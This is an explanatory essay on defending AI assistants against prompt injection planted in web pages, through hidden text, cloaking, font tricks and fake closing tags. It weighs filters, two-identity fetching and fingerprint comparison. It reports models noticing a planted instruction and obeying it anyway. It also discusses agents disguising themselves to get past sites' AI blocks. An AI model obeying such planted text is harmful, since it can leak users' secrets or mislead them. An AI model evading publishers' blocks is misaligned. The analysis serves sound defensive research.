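Rendering let search engines ignore hidden words and rank a page by its visible text, without deciding why the owner had hidden anything. An assistant can likewise render the page, remove text that fails the checks for colour, size, position and overlap, and give the model the rest. From the boot shop's page, the model would receive "Walking boots. Hand-stitched leather, £140 a pair." The same filter would have protected ChatGPT from both of the *Guardian*'s manipulated review pages, including the one that contained no instructions.

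Most instructions planted in the body of a web page are the kind this filter removes. Khodayari and colleagues found that 92% of those they could still find in ordinary page elements were hidden, although a less strict contrast test would probably lower that figure slightly.

The researchers did not test a filter that deletes hidden text. The closest thing they tested was a snapshot of the rendered page from Playwright, a program that controls a browser. Their models followed the planted instruction in 1.1% of snapshots, the same rate as for HTML and well below the rate for plain text. But the models failed on 20.3% of the HTML pages, because the code was too long for some models, compared with only 3.5% of the snapshots. Leaving out the failures raises the HTML rate to about 1.4% and barely changes the snapshot rate.

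A developer could instead keep the hidden text and rely on the model to treat it as untrusted, but this is riskier. In six of the trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems that detect phishing sites, describes another weakness. An attacker can write a fake closing tag in a comment inside a hidden element. A browser ignores the comment, but a model reading the code may treat the tag as the end of the page and the text after it as new instructions.

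Ethan Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, distinguish between browsing agents that read a page's structure, agents that use annotated screenshots, and hybrids that use both. A screenshot leaves out text behind an image or off the edge of the page, but a hybrid agent can still read it from the code. An assistant that accepts images may still read a document's text from the file instead of viewing the document as a picture. Murray found that ChatGPT could read text outside the visible area of a PDF page for this reason.

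Attackers can also evade checks on text styling. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDF files, mentions fonts that display one set of letters while a program extracting the text gets another. The displayed words may be large, black and in plain view, so tests of colour, size and position do not detect the trick. Murray argues that a detector should not depend on any one hiding method, because there are so many. Murray's tool compares the extracted text with the text that character recognition reads from an image of the page. This should expose the font trick, though it takes more computation than reading styles from the browser.

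*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning all untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models respond differently to instructions in text and in images. This defence does not filter anything, so if a program extracted the boot shop's words and drew them all in black, the hidden shoe keywords would appear in the image too. It also does not protect against instructions that an attacker has put in an image, a technique that *Clouding the Mirror* describes as a way to avoid text-only checks.

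Rendering also takes time. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to run its scripts before they checked what was visible, and few people would wait that long for each source in a chat. The check would add little delay for an assistant that already operates a browser, which has to load the page anyway. The developer of a simpler tool that only fetches code, such as the one Anthropic documented in June 2026, would have to add a browser.

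### The cost to screen-reader text

Removing everything invisible would also remove text that honest designers wrote for people who cannot see the page. Suppose the boot shop has a sale and adds labels for screen readers, using a style that hides them from everyone else:

```html
<span class="screen-reader-only">Old price</span> <s>£180</s>
<span class="screen-reader-only">Sale price</span> £140
```

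Visitors see £180 with a line through it, followed by £140. If the filter drops the hidden price labels and the text extractor drops the line, the model receives "£180 £140" and may quote the wrong price. The labels help both blind customers and programs that read plain text, because both have to tell the prices apart without the line.

Image descriptions are just as useful. Browsers do not normally display them, but they may be an assistant's only information about a photograph of the boots. A developer cannot safely exempt them all, because Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in them too.

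The length of a hidden passage is a weaker clue for an assistant than for a search engine. A search engine can flag 60 hidden keywords and ignore a three-word label, but an instruction to an assistant, such as "recommend these boots", can be as short as a harmless label. A reasonable compromise is to keep short hidden text that labels something visible, such as a price, button or picture, and to drop hidden passages that stand alone. A dishonest site owner could still label a price "best value anywhere", but could no longer supply a page of hidden reviews.

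Text in a closed accordion needs different treatment. A customer can open the panel and read the returns policy, so the assistant should keep that text or open the panel itself.

### Fetching a page under two names

A visibility filter cannot detect a cloaked page whose text is all visible. Search engines and researchers detected cloaking by requesting the same page under different identities and comparing the copies. This worked when the server treated the disguised request as an ordinary visitor's and they could repeat the downloads often enough to distinguish cloaking from normal changes to the page.

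If a server cloaks a page by checking only for the name ChatGPT-User, an assistant can get the page that people see by making a second request under a browser's name. For the fictional job candidate Natalie Carter, that page would have shown the more modest résumé. If the server also checks addresses against OpenAI's published list, the second request would have to come from an address not on the list.

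Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their user agents, screen sizes and other properties to blend in with human visitors, but did not test this. Blending in may be hard to do well. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded visits from six kinds of agent software, along with crawlers and people. It looked at request timing, the set-up of the encrypted connection, HTTP headers and behaviour on the page. No single feature was enough to identify an agent, but a classifier that combined them all separated agents, crawlers and humans without error.

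For the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and reply to a forum thread on a test site. Browser properties alone were a weak way to identify visitors. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use looked the same by this measure. Behaviour was far more distinctive. The agents' pointers jumped to each link instead of moving across the screen, and several agents pasted whole passages into forms. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while pasting with the Windows shortcut.

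A classifier that used only visitors' behaviour identified nearly all of them correctly. On a task left out of its training, however, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from almost 1 to as low as 0.63. When the classifier also used browser properties, the score stayed at 0.93 or higher. A cloaker therefore could not rely on behaviour alone to recognise an agent on an unfamiliar kind of page.

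These methods threaten assistants on long visits more than those making single requests. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, but a server has to choose the first page before the visitor has done anything on the site. An assistant that makes one disguised request and leaves reveals only its connection, its headers and perhaps some browser properties. During a longer task, such as three minutes spent booking a flight, an agent reveals much more, and a script could insert an instruction partway through the visit.

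Disguise also conflicts with what honest site owners want, since they have good reasons to identify AI visitors, such as enforcing access rules or charging for each visit. Web Bot Auth, a newer scheme, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that a site can verify who sent them. The signature helps cloakers recognize agents as much as it helps publishers. Signing is voluntary, and when Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only Manus, an agent that identifies itself, failed to complete the tasks. An assistant could sign its main request and send a second, unsigned one to check for cloaking, but a publisher that had blocked AI traffic would reasonably see the second request as evasion.

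Time is another limit. The 2016 detector that Invernizzi and colleagues built visited every page 33 times, so checking ten sources for one answer would take 330 visits. Cutting its eleven visitor profiles down to three kinds of browser kept false alarms fairly low but at least doubled the share of cloaked pages it missed.

With only two copies, an assistant could use only the statements that appear in both. It would drop Carter's inflated job titles and the request for a secret key in Zychlinski's experiment, because people received neither. It might also omit a special offer that changed between the two downloads, but it would not have to decide whether the site was cheating. The method fails if the site recognises both requests.

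### When most alarms are false

An assistant that tries to judge whether a page is cloaked has to deal with the rarity of cloaking. In tests, the 2016 detector caught 82% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest ones. If p is the share of all pages that are cloaked, the share of alarms that are right is

```
0.82 × p / (0.82 × p + 0.009 × (1 − p))
```

For 100,000 pages, the results at two different rates of cloaking are:

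| | 1 page in 100 cloaked | 1 page in 1,000 cloaked |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaked pages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 820 | 82 |
| False alarms | 891 | 899 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but one column has only a tenth as many cloaked pages. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the pages in both are uncloaked.

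Real rates will differ, because the detector was trained on shops that cloaked against Google and nobody knows how many sites cloak against assistants. For search, *Cloaker Catcher* found cloaking in about 2% of Google results for terms that spammers favoured, 0.36% of results for popular terms and 0.07% of advertisements for popular terms. At 0.36%, about a quarter of the 2016 detector's alarms would be correct. These rates may be too low, because the researchers did not visit sites from Google's IP addresses and would have missed some sites that checked them.

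Even a small false-alarm rate adds up when an assistant reads several pages. If it consults ten honest sources and each has a 0.9% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%. About one answer in twelve would omit a legitimate source or carry a needless warning.

A search engine can reduce false alarms by acting only if a page fails the test on two different days. If the errors on those days are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.9% to 0.0081% (0.009²), and the detection rate falls from 82% to 67% (0.82²). With one page in 1,000 cloaked, 89% of the remaining alarms would be right. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because some errors would recur. For example, a site that always sends software to a login page would fail both times. Other errors might be gone the next day. Some of the 2016 detector's false alarms came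 from failed connections, pages that had changed between visits, and Cloudflare's temporary "checking your browser" screen.

An assistant has to judge a page immediately, but its mistakes can do less harm than a search engine's. If it skips an honest camera review, it can usually find another, and the reviewer's site stays in the search results. A detector with many false alarms is therefore tolerable for choosing among sources. It is much less tolerable when the user has asked about a particular page, or when the assistant tells the user that a business is dishonest.

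### Penalties for sites that need only one success

Penalties worked in search because most offenders stood to lose search traffic they wanted. BMW wanted people to find its German site, and even a spammer with a disposable domain needed it to stay in the results long enough to earn back the cost of promoting it.

Assistants that choose their sources from a search index also benefit from these penalties. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied how much they benefit. According to the summary in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the retrieval stage of AI search removed traditional search spam, but manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked. A spam filter is less likely to remove a page that ranks well without spam techniques, even if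 one sentence on it is meant for the model.

The protection is weaker when the assistant fetches pages live. A user may paste in the address of a page that no search engine has checked, or an agent may follow a link to one. Tenable's test shows that even starting from a search index is not enough, because ChatGPT requested its own copy of a page that Bing had already assessed.

Removing sites quickly matters more here than it did for keyword spam. Suppose 200 assistants a day visit a site with a planted instruction, and a search engine removes the site after two days. At the average rate in the Khodayari experiment, 1.6%, the model would follow the instruction in six or seven of the 400 visits. A shop would gain very little from six extra recommendations and might lose its ranking for months, but six stolen passwords could be worth far more to a thief than the domain. The 1.6% comes from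 models that were only summarising pages, so the rate could be different for agents that can use passwords.

Penalties should therefore deter businesses that want assistants to keep recommending them, but not thieves. Many planted instructions also stay online long enough for a slow penalty to take effect. Of the pages with archived copies from three months before the October 2025 crawl, 93% already contained an instruction then. An AI company that kept a shared list of such pages could protect later users, but not the first user whose assistant reads a page.

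Penalising a whole site can punish the wrong party. Khodayari and colleagues attributed about 19% of the instructions in their Common Crawl data to outside contributors, who put them in job advertisements, marketplace listings and comments. Delisting a job board because of one employer's advertisement would hurt every other employer on it. Removing the hidden passage or excluding only that page does less damage.

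### Comparing copies in the user's browser

As a longer-term solution, Invernizzi and colleagues proposed getting the second copy from real visitors. In one version, the search engine attaches a short digest of its crawler's copy to each link in the results. When someone clicks a link, their browser compares the digest with the page it receives and warns them if the two differ greatly.

In the other version, browsers anonymously send digests of the pages they receive to the search engine. If a digest does not match, the search engine downloads the page again to rule out an ordinary update, and removes the page from the results if the mismatch remains.

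The researchers saw problems with both. An old digest would cause false warnings on news sites. Digests of pages behind a login might leak personal information, and people could send false digests to get a competitor removed. A majority vote among visitors would help against false digests, but many pages have too few visitors.

*Cloaker Catcher*, published in 2017, is a working example of the first approach. This Chrome extension runs when someone clicks on a Google result or advertisement. It skips sites the person has visited before and sites on its lists of known good and bad addresses. For any other site, it asks a server for a summary of the copies that a crawler received, then compares that summary with the visitor's copy. The comparison runs on the visitor's computer, so the server receives the page's address but not its contents.

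The summary relies on a fingerprint called Simhash. The software lists the words on the page, along with every sequence of two or three words, and turns each item into a string of 64 ones and zeros. At each position, every one adds a point to the total and every zero subtracts a point. If the total is positive, the fingerprint has a one at that position, and otherwise a zero. Pages with most of their words in common get fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. The software makes another fingerprint from the HTML tags.

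The server's crawler visits each page several times to learn how much it normally changes. For the text, the extension treats the visitor's copy as suspicious if

```
d > 15 + m + 2.1 × s
```

where d is the number of positions in which the visitor's fingerprint differs from the average of the crawler's, m is the average difference among the crawler's own copies, and s is how much those differences vary. If a page has an m of 4 and an s of 2, the limit is 23.2 positions. A page with no words in common with the crawler's copy would differ in about 32 and fail.

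Using text and tags together, the system caught 97.1% of cloaked pages in a labelled set of 6,503 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. The false-alarm rate across the whole web would be lower, because the researchers had left out pages whose two copies were the same. Extracting and comparing the fingerprints took around 100 milliseconds on average, excluding network delay, and longer for large pages. That delay would be acceptable for an assistant. But if the server has no summary for a page, it lets the visitor through and starts making one from five crawls an hour apart, so the first assistant to visit an unfamiliar page would get no protection.

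Cloaker Catcher also uses the crawler's copy as the reference for checking the visitor's, because a scammer shows Google the harmless page. Cloaking aimed at AI assistants often reverses this. In SPLX's tests, people received the harmless page and AI tools received the false one, so the right reference was a person's copy. Cloaker Catcher's design fits Tenable's case better, because Bing's crawler had received the harmless page. If Bing had attached a digest of that page to its results, ChatGPT could have checked the page it fetched against the digest.

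Even then, a single planted sentence would probably have passed. Suppose a page produces 2,000 different words and word sequences, and the server adds a 20-word instruction for the assistant. Those 20 words produce at most 57 new items: 20 single words, 19 pairs and 18 triples. The expected difference between the two fingerprints is then

```
64 / π × arccos(√(2,000 / 2,057)) ≈ 3.4
```

or about 3 positions, far below the minimum of 15 for a warning. Invernizzi and colleagues recognised that a cloaker could escape by changing very little, but thought this would cost the cloaker business, because few people click on one small new button. That reasoning does not hold for an assistant, which may read every sentence on the page. To catch a one-line instruction, the software would have to compare the actual sentences, with a greater risk to privacy and more false alarms from ordinary edits.

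An agent inside the user's browser can avoid much of this difficulty. When the user asks about a page that is already open, the agent can read the copy the browser has loaded, so the site receives no separate request from an AI company's servers. Wang and colleagues note that such agents connect from the user's own network and have generic user-agent strings, so a site cannot use either to tell them from a person.

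The advantage shrinks once the agent starts clicking and typing, because the site can then recognise it by its behaviour. The shared copy may also contain hidden text, as it did when Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat's sidebar in 2023. An agent in the browser therefore still needs the visibility filter, but can run it on a page the browser has already rendered.

### Instructions in plain sight

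Even a perfect filter for hidden text would leave visible instructions in place. Zychlinski recommends stripping hidden elements from pages, but that would not have removed the request for a secret key in Zychlinski's own experiment. It also would not have affected Thomas Germain's article about hot dogs, which contained no hidden text.

A page can also influence a model without giving it instructions. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of people who search for the best and cheapest smartphone. An AI search engine is likely to recommend a site that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones", even if the claim is false. According to the paper, it is hard to say where honest optimisation ends, because search engines have long approved of pages that match what people search for.

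Li and colleagues tested seven methods of rewriting visible text to attract citations from AI search. The methods add statistics, citations and an authoritative tone but keep the facts the same, so fact-checking and searches for planted instructions don't detect them. Across five models, the rewriting succeeded 50.32% of the time on average. The researchers then trained a ranking program to prefer the original pages and gave the models written advice on choosing sources. Together these reduced the success rate to 6.20%, while the models' use of honest evidence fell to 94.12% of its earlier level. Some of that drop is hard to avoid because good honest pages also contain statistics and citations.

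If every assistant removed hidden text, some attackers would make their instructions visible instead. Few site owners plant visible instructions now, but this may be because hiding them is easy and still works.

The best reply to the objection is that filtering out hidden text removes the manipulation that users have no chance of noticing. Someone who doubts an assistant's glowing summary of a camera can open the page and read the reviews, but if the glowing reviews are in white text on a white background, they will see only the bad ones and can't tell where the summary came from. A site owner who manipulates visible text also risks being caught by customers, competitors and search engine reviewers.

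This is a good reason to remove hidden text, but it depends on somebody looking at the page. Many people use an assistant to avoid opening pages themselves, and an agent can send a password to a stranger before its user has seen anything. Opening the page does not help against cloaking either, because the site sends the user a different copy from the one it sends the assistant.

Developers therefore also need defences that work whether or not the text is visible. Zychlinski suggests splitting an agent into two models. One reads web pages, has few powers, and passes its findings in a fixed format to the other, which plans the work and never sees the pages. If the model that reads the documentation has no access to the secret key, it cannot reveal it, however convincing the request. A false review could still get through, because the first model might pass it on as an ordinary fact about the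 camera.
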